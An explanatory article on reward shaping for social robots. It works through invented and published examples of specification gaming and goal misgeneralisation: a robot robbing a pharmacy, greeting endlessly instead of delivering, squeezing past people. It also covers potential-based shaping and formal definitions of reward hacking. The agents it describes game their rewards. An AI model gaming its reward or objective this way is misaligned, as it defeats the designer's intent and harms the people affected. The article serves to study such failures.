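# Reward shaping for social behaviour in robots: how rewards for polite conduct are gamed or misgeneralise

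## How robots learn conduct from rewards, and the two ways it fails

Reward shaping for social behaviour is a way of training robots, and simulated versions of them, to act considerately around people. Engineers give the robot points for conduct such as keeping its distance, waiting its turn or greeting someone, on top of the points it earns for doing its job. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total. The points are the agent's only feedback, so anything the designer left out of them has no influence on its training.

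### The pharmacy errand

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology give the example of a robot sent to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. In Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), the robot could wait in line, deal politely with the pharmacists, or rob the pharmacy and run. With nothing else to go on, it would learn to rob, because robbery is the fastest and cheapest option. A passage from their paper, reproduced in everwas' *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016), attributes this to the scoring. Getting the medicine earns a large reward, each action carries a small penalty, and robbing the pharmacy is quicker than waiting. Riedl said in Science Friday's *How do you teach a robot right from wrong* that such robots are not intentionally rude and are only trying to "super-optimize".

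The *state* is everything about the situation at a given moment that affects what happens next. In this errand, it includes where the robot stands, whether it has money and whether it holds a prescription. An *action* is one thing the robot can do in a state, such as moving left or handing over cash. The *reward function* is the rule that gives the robot a number for each step. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward.

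In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) turned the errand into a small simulation called Pharmacy World. An agent moves on a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy; there is no physical robot and no queue. The agent can buy medicine or steal it. To get a prescription it must first have an examination, which fails one time in four, so its policy has to respond to the result rather than follow a fixed list of moves. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic, then the bank, then the pharmacy, and took the strong drugs home. If the examination at the clinic failed, it tried the doctor's office after the bank. If both examinations failed (about one run in sixteen), it bought the weak drugs, which need no prescription.

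The agent behaved this well because its reward included points for each stage of a proper visit. Harrison and Riedl expected that an agent given points only for obtaining the strong drugs would steal them, since stealing takes the fewest actions. They inferred this from the environment, as the agent whose behaviour they report had points for each stage from the start.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a robot earns 100 points for delivering the medicine and loses 1 for each action. If robbing takes 10 actions, and queueing and paying takes 30, robbing scores 90 points and paying scores 70. A bonus for waiting and paying changes the outcome only if it is bigger than 20. With a bonus of 15, waiting and paying scores only 85, so the robot still robs.

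Haste can also get in by a less visible route. Designers usually apply a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. The agent then maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₖ is the reward k steps from now. Pharmacy World used γ = 1, so that later points counted in full. For a later simulation, of a bank robbery, Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, used 0.9. Put 0.9 into the invented errand and drop the charge per action altogether. The 100 points are now worth about 35 if they lie ten steps away and about 4 if they lie thirty steps away, so robbery wins again, although nobody asked the robot to hurry. And a bonus paid on delivery would have to exceed 720 points to make honesty the better choice, where a little over 20 was enough before.

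The right reward for polite conduct depends partly on settings unrelated to politeness. In Pharmacy World, Harrison and Riedl knew of no definitive way to set the points for each stage of the visit. They used 10 as a base value because it produced acceptable behaviour, and thought this value was probably specific to that environment.

### Why manners are hard to put into points

A reward for polite conduct can come from three sources. Designers can write it by hand, as in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), where a formula subtracts points once the robot comes within 20 centimetres of a person. They can learn it from observers who signal approval or disapproval of what the agent does. Or they can derive it from stories people have written about the same task, as Harrison and Riedl did with Quixote, a system that rewards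 an agent for following the course of events in those stories.

Whichever source they use, they are trying to reward *how* the robot does a task, but a task reward mostly measures whether the task got done. Riedl, writing in HuffPost, asked why people in a restaurant don't run into the kitchen and grab food, which would be quicker than ordering and leave them just as full. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) proposes keeping the two kinds of reward apart, so that task designers can concentrate on objective measures and deal with norms separately. That seems sensible, though somebody still has to supply the norms.

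The norms also shift with the situation. Standing a metre behind a stranger is correct in a queue but unnerving in an empty shop. Even the penalty for a collision can depend on the circumstances. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) deducts more points when a robot actively runs into a pedestrian than when the collision is "passive", on the grounds that the robot is not entirely responsible for a passive collision. A bystander can usually see who walked into whom, but the designer has to turn that judgement into a condition that a computer can check many times a minute.

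Whether a robot has behaved well is judged by the people around it, and sensors cannot measure their opinion directly. Designers therefore reward a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. *KinematicRL* (2026), for example, rewards interpersonal distance as a "practical geometric surrogate for human comfort". Distance is a reasonable choice because people generally dislike a machine brushing past them, but a robot can still make someone uneasy by following them at exactly the permitted distance.

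Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, considered it intractable to write a complete set of values or rewards by hand for anything as complex as the real world, and so turned to stories as a source. Riedl also saw a problem with this approach. People write stories for other people and leave out what everyone already knows. For example, a story about a trip to the pharmacy seldom mentions that the customer did not climb over the counter.

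### Two failures and a test to separate them

Rewards for manners go wrong in two ways, and the remedies differ, so it is worth being exact about which is which.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term, also known as reward hacking, as behaviour that satisfies the objective as written but misses the outcome the designer intended. Their example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, which it raised by flipping the block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would have missed. A reward that once produced polite robots can therefore produce rude ones when reused with a stronger algorithm.

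*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) links the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It also cites a classification of faulty proxies by Pan and colleagues that applies easily to the pharmacy. A queueing bonus of 15 points when the job needs more than 20 is an error of weighting. Rewarding distance when the aim is comfort is what they call an ontological error, because the reward uses the wrong quantity to capture the idea. A reward that counts only the customers in front of the camera has an error of scope.

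In *goal misgeneralisation*, a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal even though its reward was specified correctly (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). The usual example is a video-game agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the end of the level during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

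That definition requires the robot to act competently, so it excludes a robot that spins on the spot in an unfamiliar shop, which has stopped working. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the distinction. The agent does well by the training reward, U, in the training situations. In new situations it does very badly by U but well by some other goal, Ũ. U and Ũ lead to the same behaviour in the training situations, so no amount of watching the agent there would reveal which one it had learned.

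A designer can tell these two failures apart by scoring the robot's behaviour with the reward function exactly as written, then comparing the total with what the intended behaviour would have earned. If the bad behaviour scores as high or higher, the reward is at fault. If it scores badly, and the robot did it skilfully in a situation unlike its training, the learned goal is at fault.

Two invented variants of the errand illustrate the test. In one, the designer tries to stop the robberies by giving the robot 2 points for every step it spends in line. Each run lasts at most 500 steps, the honest customer spends 15 of its 30 actions queueing, and the other numbers are unchanged.

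| Policy | Actions | Total without the bonus | Total with 2 points per step in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob the pharmacy | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Queue, pay, go home | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Let everyone else go first until time is nearly up, then pay and go home | 500 | −400 | 570 |

With the bonus, queueing earns more than robbery, as the designer wanted, but a third policy earns far more than either. The robot keeps letting other customers go ahead and delivers the medicine at the last possible moment, to a person who has been ill in bed the whole time. By the test this is specification gaming, because it earns 570 points and the intended behaviour earns 100, even though a bystander might find it charming.

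In the other variant, the designer has corrected the reward. The robot gets a single bonus of 40 points for buying the medicine in its turn and loses 60 for going ahead of anyone who arrived earlier. In every practice pharmacy, the customers lined up along a rope leading to the counter. The robot then enters a shop where the rope marks off an empty aisle and the customers are waiting along the opposite wall. It follows the rope, reaches the counter ahead of six people, pays correctly and leaves, all in 15 actions. This earns it 25 points (100 − 15 − 60), whereas waiting its turn would have taken 30 actions and earned 110. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was correct but the robot had learned to follow ropes.

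The 60-point penalty in the new shop had no influence on the robot, since training never included such a shop. The test can therefore show a designer where to look, but it can't explain why the robot learned to respond to the rope rather than the people. It also needs a reward that someone can check for any situation, which is easy with a formula and much harder with a crowd of human raters. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* discusses this problem with InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human ratings, which would give advice on how to rob a grocery store. The fault was misgeneralisation if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, and specification gaming if they would not. The model's developers guessed that some raters would have scored the advice high and others low, so the test gives no clear result for that answer. The post predicts that such cases will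 become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated.

The two failures can also combine. Suppose a company asks customers to rate clips of its robot in pharmacies, then trains a *reward model*, a program that predicts the ratings. The customers rate every clip sensibly, and they always give top marks when the robot stands still behind another person. The company then moves the robot to a hospital corridor and continues training it there, with the reward model as the only source of reward. When a nurse needs to back a bed out past the robot, the reward model gives full marks for standing still, so the robot learns to block the corridor.

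This is specification gaming relative to the reward model, because blocking the corridor scores highly. But the customers would have marked the blocking down, so the reward model misgeneralised from ratings that were all correct. Both descriptions seem right, because the robot exploited the reward model's error. Krakovna and colleagues list poor generalisation among the ways a learned reward can be wrong, and suggest correcting it with further feedback. Here that would mean collecting ratings from people in the corridor, including the nurse, while the robot is still learning how to behave there.

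## When a bonus for good manners changes the best policy

In a well-known case of a bonus that backfired, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage from their paper quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned rewards on roughly half of each circle and received no penalty on the rest.

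In an example from Klassen's lecture slides, a row of positions leads to a goal worth 100 points, and the agent loses 1 point for each step. The designer then adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back gains the agent 1 point. If the run has no time limit and γ is 1, an agent that keeps moving back and forth will eventually earn more than it could have by reaching the goal.

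Randløv and Alstrøm only wanted the bicycle to reach its goal, so the circling was clearly a fault. With a bonus for manners, it is harder to tell whether new behaviour is a fault, because the bonus is meant to change what the robot does.

### A robot that greets and never delivers

An imaginary office robot has a parcel to deliver. It starts beside a receptionist, and the recipient is five steps away. Delivery earns 10 points and ends the run, each greeting earns 1 point, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. A greeting takes one step, and the robot needs one more step to turn away and back before it can greet the receptionist again. The designer wants the robot to greet the receptionist once and then deliver the parcel.

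- Greeting every second step for ever earns 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3.
- Greeting once and delivering five steps later earns 1 + 10 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 8.7.
- Delivering without a greeting earns 10 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 8.1, since the parcel arrives one step sooner.

The robot never delivers, which makes this a case of specification gaming.

A smaller bonus would fix the problem in this office. If each greeting is worth between about 0.41 and 0.84 points, the best policy is to greet once and deliver. Below that range the robot doesn't greet at all, and above it the robot never stops greeting. But the range depends on the building. With the recipient twenty steps away, it falls to between about 0.19 and 0.39, so a half-point bonus that makes the robot greet once in a short corridor makes it greet endlessly in a long one. Raising γ to 0.99 in the original office also lowers the range, to between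 about 0.10 and 0.19. Harrison and Riedl's Quixote has a built-in guard against repeated actions, but a plain bonus per greeting does not.

### How the potential terms cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what kind of bonus avoids such loops. The designer first gives every state a number, its *potential*, written Φ (phi). States nearer the goal might get higher potentials, for example. Whenever the agent takes an action a that moves it from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

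F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F does not change which policies are best, whatever potentials the designer chose and however the environment responds to the agent. They also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, may cause a worse policy to earn the most reward unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

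The first half of the theorem follows from adding up the extra rewards along a path. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Discounted back to the start, the extra rewards are:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first line cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) goes the same way. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains it, each step takes back the potential that the step before it added. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for a path of N steps, which leaves

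γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, because the agent has not yet acted when it is in s₀. The other term, γᴺΦ(s_N), could change which policy is best, because s_N depends on the agent's actions. In a run that never ends, this term approaches zero as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

In a run that ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Grześ shows why with two goals. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of zero, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for entering the valuable goal and 1,000γ for entering the worthless one. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent picks the worthless goal. Any state in which a run stops counts as final, including the robot's state when a time limit expires. When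 γ is 1, Klassen also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state.

The cancellation holds from any state, not only the start. Klassen shows that the potential lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep their order. This is true whichever policy the agent follows afterwards, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

A potential that rises by 3 with each position fixes the problem in Klassen's row of positions. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. Going there and back therefore loses 2 points in total, as it did without a bonus.

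We can also define a potential for the greeting robot, with a value of 1 in the state "has just greeted" and zero in every other state, including delivery. A greeting then earns 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95 points. On the next step the robot leaves that state and loses 1 point, which is worth 0.95 when discounted by one step, so the gain and the loss cancel. With a potential of 100, the robot would gain 95 points and lose 95 after discounting.

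| Policy | Total with 1 point per greeting | Total with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Greet every second step for ever | 10.3 | 0 |
| Greet once, then deliver | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Deliver without greeting | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The loop has gone and the parcel arrives. But the robot now walks past the receptionist without a word.

### Why the guarantee is the wrong one for manners

As intended, the theorem preserves the best policy of the task reward. Here that policy is to skip the greeting, because greeting takes a step and earns no task reward. The pharmacy errand has the same problem. With γ at 1 and final potentials at zero, any potential shifts the totals for robbing and for paying by the same amount, so robbing still scores 20 points more.

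*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) emphasises that the ordering of policies stays the same whether or not the potential is correct. A bad guess therefore leaves the best policy intact, which is reassuring if the only aim is faster learning. But it also means that even a flawless judgement of politeness, entered as a potential, would not make the robot switch from robbery to queueing.

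Revising the potential as people react to the robot doesn't help either. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates a result by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) that extends the guarantee to potentials that change during training. For this to hold, each step must subtract the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state and add the new state's potential as it was when the agent reached it. The terms then cancel as before, including any changes made in response to people's reactions.

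A potential does affect how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent that starts with the potentials added to its estimates of future reward. If the potential rises as the robot gets nearer to the medicine, the robot may learn to rob the pharmacy sooner. If the potential favours the queue, the robot may queue politely early in training and then, with enough practice, learn to rob the pharmacy anyway. An engineer who stopped training while the robot was still queueing could easily conclude that the shaping had worked.

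Wiewiora's equivalence applies to learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, and Bahrpeyma warns against extending it to neural networks without qualification. Bahrpeyma also cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in deep reinforcement learning, which uses such networks. They found that adding a constant to the potential made shaping more effective, although the constant should make no difference in the idealised theory.

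Potential-based shaping is suitable for manners when the polite policy is already the best one and the agent is merely slow to find it. For example, letting passengers out of a lift before getting in is polite and usually also the quickest way to get in, so a robot could safely learn it through potential-based shaping.

Otherwise, the designer has to put manners into the objective itself. In the greeting example, one way is to deliberately break the rule about final states. Every state after the first greeting gets a potential of 1, including the final state at delivery. Greeting once and delivering then leaves 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, uncancelled, for a total of about 8.5. A silent delivery earns 8.1 and endless greeting still earns zero, so the robot greets once and delivers the parcel, as the designer wanted.

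In effect, the designer has added 0.95 points to any delivery that follows a greeting. This is a new objective, and the theorem does not establish whether it is a good one. The bonus was enough to make greeting worthwhile because a greeting took only one step. The robot also receives the same bonus however many people it greets, so a robot that passes six colleagues has reason to greet only one of them.

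Bahrpeyma points out that, under the converse in Ng and colleagues' theorem, no other form of bonus is safe in *every* environment, but some are safe under extra conditions. One example, by Forbes and colleagues, lets a bonus depend on everything the agent has done so far, as long as later deductions cancel it completely by the end of the run. However, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potentials remain the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment responds. All of this work is about keeping the best policy unchanged. A designer who wants to change it needs to know whether a reward that only approximates good manners is safe to maximise.

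### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the danger. Let J₁(π) be the average discounted total that a policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) the average under another. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

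J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if the set of policies contains a pair, π and π′, where switching from π to π′ raises the total for one reward and lowers it for the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, even if some switches raise one total and leave the other unchanged.

The original greeting bonus fails this test. Suppose the designer's true reward counts only the delivery and the first greeting. Switching from greeting once to greeting endlessly raises the proxy total from 8.7 to 10.3 and cuts the true total from 8.7 to 1.

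Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. When the rooms differ in importance, a proxy that ignores the differences may or may not be hackable, depending on the true values. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone.

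So a proxy can leave things out and still be safe, at least when a robot has only eight options. The main theorem shows that this stops being true once the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all those that differ from it by small changes in the probabilities of its actions. A reward is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same total. On a set that contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must rank all the policies identically. The paper's abstract states this more loosely, as a requirement that one of the rewards be constant.

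Adding a potential-based shaping term to the task reward doesn't change how policies are ranked. The original and shaped rewards are therefore an unhackable pair, but for the same reason the added term could not get the robot to greet anyone.

A coin toss shows why the requirement is so strict. Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on which policy is best and which is worst, but a third policy lies 30% of the way from worst to best by the true reward and 70% of the way by the proxy. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the start of each run and follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, it averages 50% on both scales. Switching from the third policy to the coin toss therefore raises the true total and lowers the proxy total, so the rewards are hackable. They are unhackable only if every policy lies at the same percentage on both scales.

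Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies with a memory, since the robot has to remember how the coin landed. Policies without a memory need a different proof, which uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its *visit counts*. These counts measure how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only those that rarely act at random, because both sets contain open sets. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, but it assumes nothing about how the environment responds. Skalse and colleagues left more general environments for future work. These would include a robot moving continuously along a corridor.

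For a finite list of policies, by contrast, they found that some non-trivial proxy is always unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. This is always the case when there are only two policies. If a robot can only rob the pharmacy or pay, any reward that distinguishes between the two either ranks them as the designer does or reverses them. The 2026 paper describes the omission as a minor oversight. It also re-derives the main theorem from a broader theory that covers agents planning with a faulty model of their surroundings.

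Skalse and colleagues cautiously concluded that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if the designer really cares about broad human values. They suggested restricting the available policies, limiting how hard the agent optimises, or using methods that do not rely only on maximising a reward, such as constrained reinforcement learning, where norms could limit the robot's actions.

It is less clear how much this should worry a robot designer. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however slight the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to determine whether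 the policy produced by training is good, bad or catastrophic. Hackable proxies include both one that slightly overrates a nod compared with a spoken greeting and one that produces a robot that never delivers anything.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition of reward hacking closer to what designers do. They start from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer has in mind, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under that policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated when people drive normally. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition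 as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

The greeting robot also meets this definition. Suppose the base policy is a courteous colleague who greets once and delivers. The proxy and the true reward are identical at every step the colleague takes, so they correlate perfectly. Yet the robot that maximises the proxy earns a true total of 1, while the colleague earns 8.7. Nobody could have found the flaw by watching the colleague, because the colleague never greets the same person twice on one errand.

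Engineers often look for reward hacking during training. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the usual warning sign is a proxy total that rises from one training step to the next while independently measured performance falls. The paper adds that this sign can be absent, because an exploit may be present from the start. For example, a robot that learns to greet people endlessly before it has ever delivered a parcel would show no fall in deliveries.

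## Hand-written rewards for moving politely among people

A robot can be polite just by keeping out of people's way. Engineers call this *social navigation*, and they usually train the robot in simulation with a hand-written reward. One example is JESSI, a navigation system from October 2026 described in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*. JESSI scans its surroundings with a laser and chooses a speed and a turning rate four times a second. The core of its reward comes from CADRL, a 2017 collision-avoidance system, and other systems have used the same core in between.

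### The standard reward, term by term

At each step, JESSI receives

R = R_base + 0.03 × R_prog + 0.0075 × R_rot

The first term, R_base, depends on what happens during the step:

- Arriving at the goal earns 1 point.
- Touching a person costs 0.5 points.
- Touching an obstacle, such as a wall, costs 0.05 points.
- Coming within 0.2 metres of a person without touching them costs (0.2 − d) × 0.25 / 2 points. Here d is the gap in metres between the robot's edge and the nearest person, and 0.25 is the length of a step in seconds.
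- Anything else earns nothing.

The 0.2 metres is the *discomfort distance*, the gap below which the robot starts to lose points. It is the only part of the formula that directly deals with comfort.

R_prog rewards the robot for getting closer to the goal. Without it, a robot that starts out moving mostly at random would seldom reach the goal, and so would seldom learn from the point for arriving. If R_prog subtracts as much for moving away as it adds for moving closer, it is almost potential-based, and the robot gains nothing by going round in circles as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did.

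R_rot penalises fast turning, which makes the path smoother. Smoothness is another proxy for politeness, because people can anticipate a robot that turns gradually. However, a robot can also drive smoothly straight at someone.

### What it costs to pass too close

At four steps per second, the discomfort penalty is 0.5 points per second for each metre by which the robot falls short of the comfortable distance. At 0.1 metres from a person, the robot loses 0.0125 points per step, so one second at that distance loses it 0.05 points, a twentieth of the reward for arriving.

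Whether this is enough depends on what the robot would lose by waiting or going round. The paper gives no discount factor, so these calculations use γ = 0.99 from *Socially Integrated Navigation* (Flögel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which has time steps of similar length (0.2 seconds). Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second, progress is counted in metres, and the goal is 18 seconds away, about the average journey in JESSI's first set of tests. Ignoring the small penalty for turning, the rest of the journey is worth about 0.87 points. Each second of delay reduces this by roughly 4%, or 0.034 points.

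| Gap to the person | Cost per step | Cost per second | Longest delay worth accepting to avoid one second at this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.01875 | 0.075 | 2.2 seconds |
| 10 cm | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 1.4 seconds |
| 15 cm | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 0.7 seconds |
| 20 cm or more | 0 | 0 | none |

So the penalty has some effect at very short range. The robot would wait a little over a second to avoid spending a second 10 centimetres from someone. But if a group would take ten seconds to clear the doorway, the robot would lose about 0.29 points by waiting, nearly six times as much as by squeezing past, so it squeezes past.

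The last row is the bigger problem, because a robot that passes everybody at 21 centimetres loses no reward. A wider path usually takes longer, so training pushes the robot towards 21 centimetres.

People generally want more room than that. The anthropologist Edward Hall described four zones around the body (intimate, personal, social and public) whose sizes vary with culture and setting. Flögel and colleagues gave their simulated people personal spaces of up to 0.8 metres to cover the intimate and personal zones. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) used 0.45 metres as a typical radius for the personal zone and 1 metre for the social zone. Engineers chose these distances based on Hall's theory, not by asking people how close these particular robots should come.

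JESSI's developers also used a larger distance when they tested the robot. The reward gave it no reason to stay more than 0.2 metres from people, but they measured how much of each journey it spent more than 0.5 metres from everyone. In the first set of tests, the version that did best on this measure scored about 90%.

The formula has two further loopholes. The penalty accumulates each second, so a robot that passes a standing person twice as fast receives half the penalty, although most people would find the faster pass more alarming. Only the nearest person counts, so driving between two people adds no more penalty than passing one of them at the same distance. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) lists not passing through a conversation among the norms such robots should follow. A robot that drove between two people talking would often score higher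 than one that went round them, which is specification gaming.

### When the penalty is too strong

Raising the penalty, the obvious fix, can stop the robot from moving at all. If the designer multiplies it by twenty, the robot loses about 1 point for a second spent 10 centimetres from someone, more than the 0.87 points it can earn by completing its journey. If every route to the goal involves such a second, the best policy is to stay put for ever, because the formula has no penalty for standing still. The robot also now loses more points for a second next to someone than for touching them, which still carries a penalty of 0.5 points. If a collision ends the run, a robot stuck in a crowd could lose fewer points by bumping into somebody.

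Roboticists call a version of this the *freezing robot problem*. Flögel and colleagues explain that it affects systems that first predict where people will walk and then plan a path around the predictions. When the predictions are very uncertain, the planner can find no collision-free path, and the robot stops. A trained robot can also freeze without predicting anything, if it was penalised too heavily during training for moving near people.

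Zhu, Raju and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of this in *EmoBipedNav*, where they trained Digit, a two-legged robot, in a physics simulator. Digit lost 0.1 points for each walking step inside somebody's discomfort zone. When they raised the penalty to 0.6, Digit became more cautious, so it intruded less often but took longer to reach the goal.

The size of the increase helps to explain the caution. Each step inside a discomfort zone now lost Digit 0.6 points, as much as a collision and more than the 0.5 it earned for reaching the goal. Digit also earned 0.3 points for each metre of progress, or 2.4 over its 8-metre course, so five steps of intrusion would cancel everything it could earn. Zhu and colleagues left out the detailed results for lack of space, so only the direction of the trade-off is known. They went back to a penalty of 0.1 and called their final combination of rewards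 "feasible and suboptimal".

Widening the discomfort distance has a similar effect. In *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained the same navigation system with several fixed distances and tested it among simulated pedestrians who moved partly at random. The robot often collided when the distance was zero and often ran out of time when it was more than 0.1 metres. At 0.1 metres, it did well among fairly predictable pedestrians but badly among erratic ones. JESSI reached most of its goals with a distance of 0.2 metres, so a distance that works for one system and crowd may not work for another.

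Some of the other navigation systems tested alongside JESSI seem to have kept further from people by taking longer. The three that kept furthest away stayed more than half a metre from people for 92% to 94% of their journeys, but ran out of time in 13% to 21% of runs. The three versions of JESSI kept that distance for 88% to 90% of the journey and ran out of time in 3% to 4% of runs. But standing still does not guarantee that a robot gives people room. The Dynamic Window Approach, a classic planner that treats people as ordinary obstacles, had the most time-outs (32%) and kept that distance for the smallest share of the journey (80%).

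### A different distance for each person

A designer can vary the distance if no single one suits everybody. Zhu and colleagues based the distance on the pedestrian's facial expression, citing psychological experiments in which people kept further from angry or sad faces than from happy ones. The robot, Digit, had to stay 0.2 metres from a happy pedestrian, 0.35 from a neutral one and 0.5 from anyone who looked angry, sad, fearful or surprised.

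They compared this with a fixed distance of 0.2 metres over 500 simulated runs, counting the steps Digit spent inside each kind of discomfort zone. Steps too close to unhappy pedestrians fell 11%, from 1,352 to 1,198. Steps too close to happy pedestrians rose slightly, from 50 to 56, and steps too close to stationary obstacles rose from 51 to 213. Because the room was the same size, Digit made space for unhappy people by walking closer to the obstacles. That may be a good trade-off if the obstacles are pillars, but it would be a bad one if they were people sitting down.

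The new proxy for how much room someone wants is the facial expression a camera detects. When one simulated pedestrian's expression changed every two seconds, the count for unhappy pedestrians rose back to 1,317, erasing most of the gain. On the real robot, the software reads faces only once every two seconds and treats any face it can't see as neutral. A person walking away from Digit therefore gets 0.35 metres however they feel, although they are the least likely to notice it coming. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the real robot among pedestrians but reported no ratings from those pedestrians.

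Flögel and colleagues based the robot's reward on the simulated people around it. Each person had a personal space of between 0 and 0.8 metres, which the robot couldn't see. At every step the robot lost points for being inside somebody's space and for moving at a different speed from the people around it. It had to work out how much room each person wanted from the way they moved, since they stepped aside to protect their space.

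In 100 runs with mixed crowds, this robot intruded on personal space 34 times. A robot with the same memory of recent movements, but trained to keep a fixed 0.2 metres from everyone, intruded 632 times. The new robot took slightly longer paths but slightly less time. The comparison somewhat favours the new robot, because the count used the same personal spaces it had been trained to respect, and the other robot had not been trained on them.

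The formula also introduces new weaknesses. It averages the penalties over everyone within a certain radius, so the robot loses 1.1 points for intruding on a lone person but only 0.22 if four others are nearby. The term for matching speeds, a proxy for fitting in, penalises the robot for driving past people who are standing still. At 1 metre per second, it loses 0.26 points per second and earns only 0.1 points for progress, which gives it a reason to stop too. All of this work took place in simulation.

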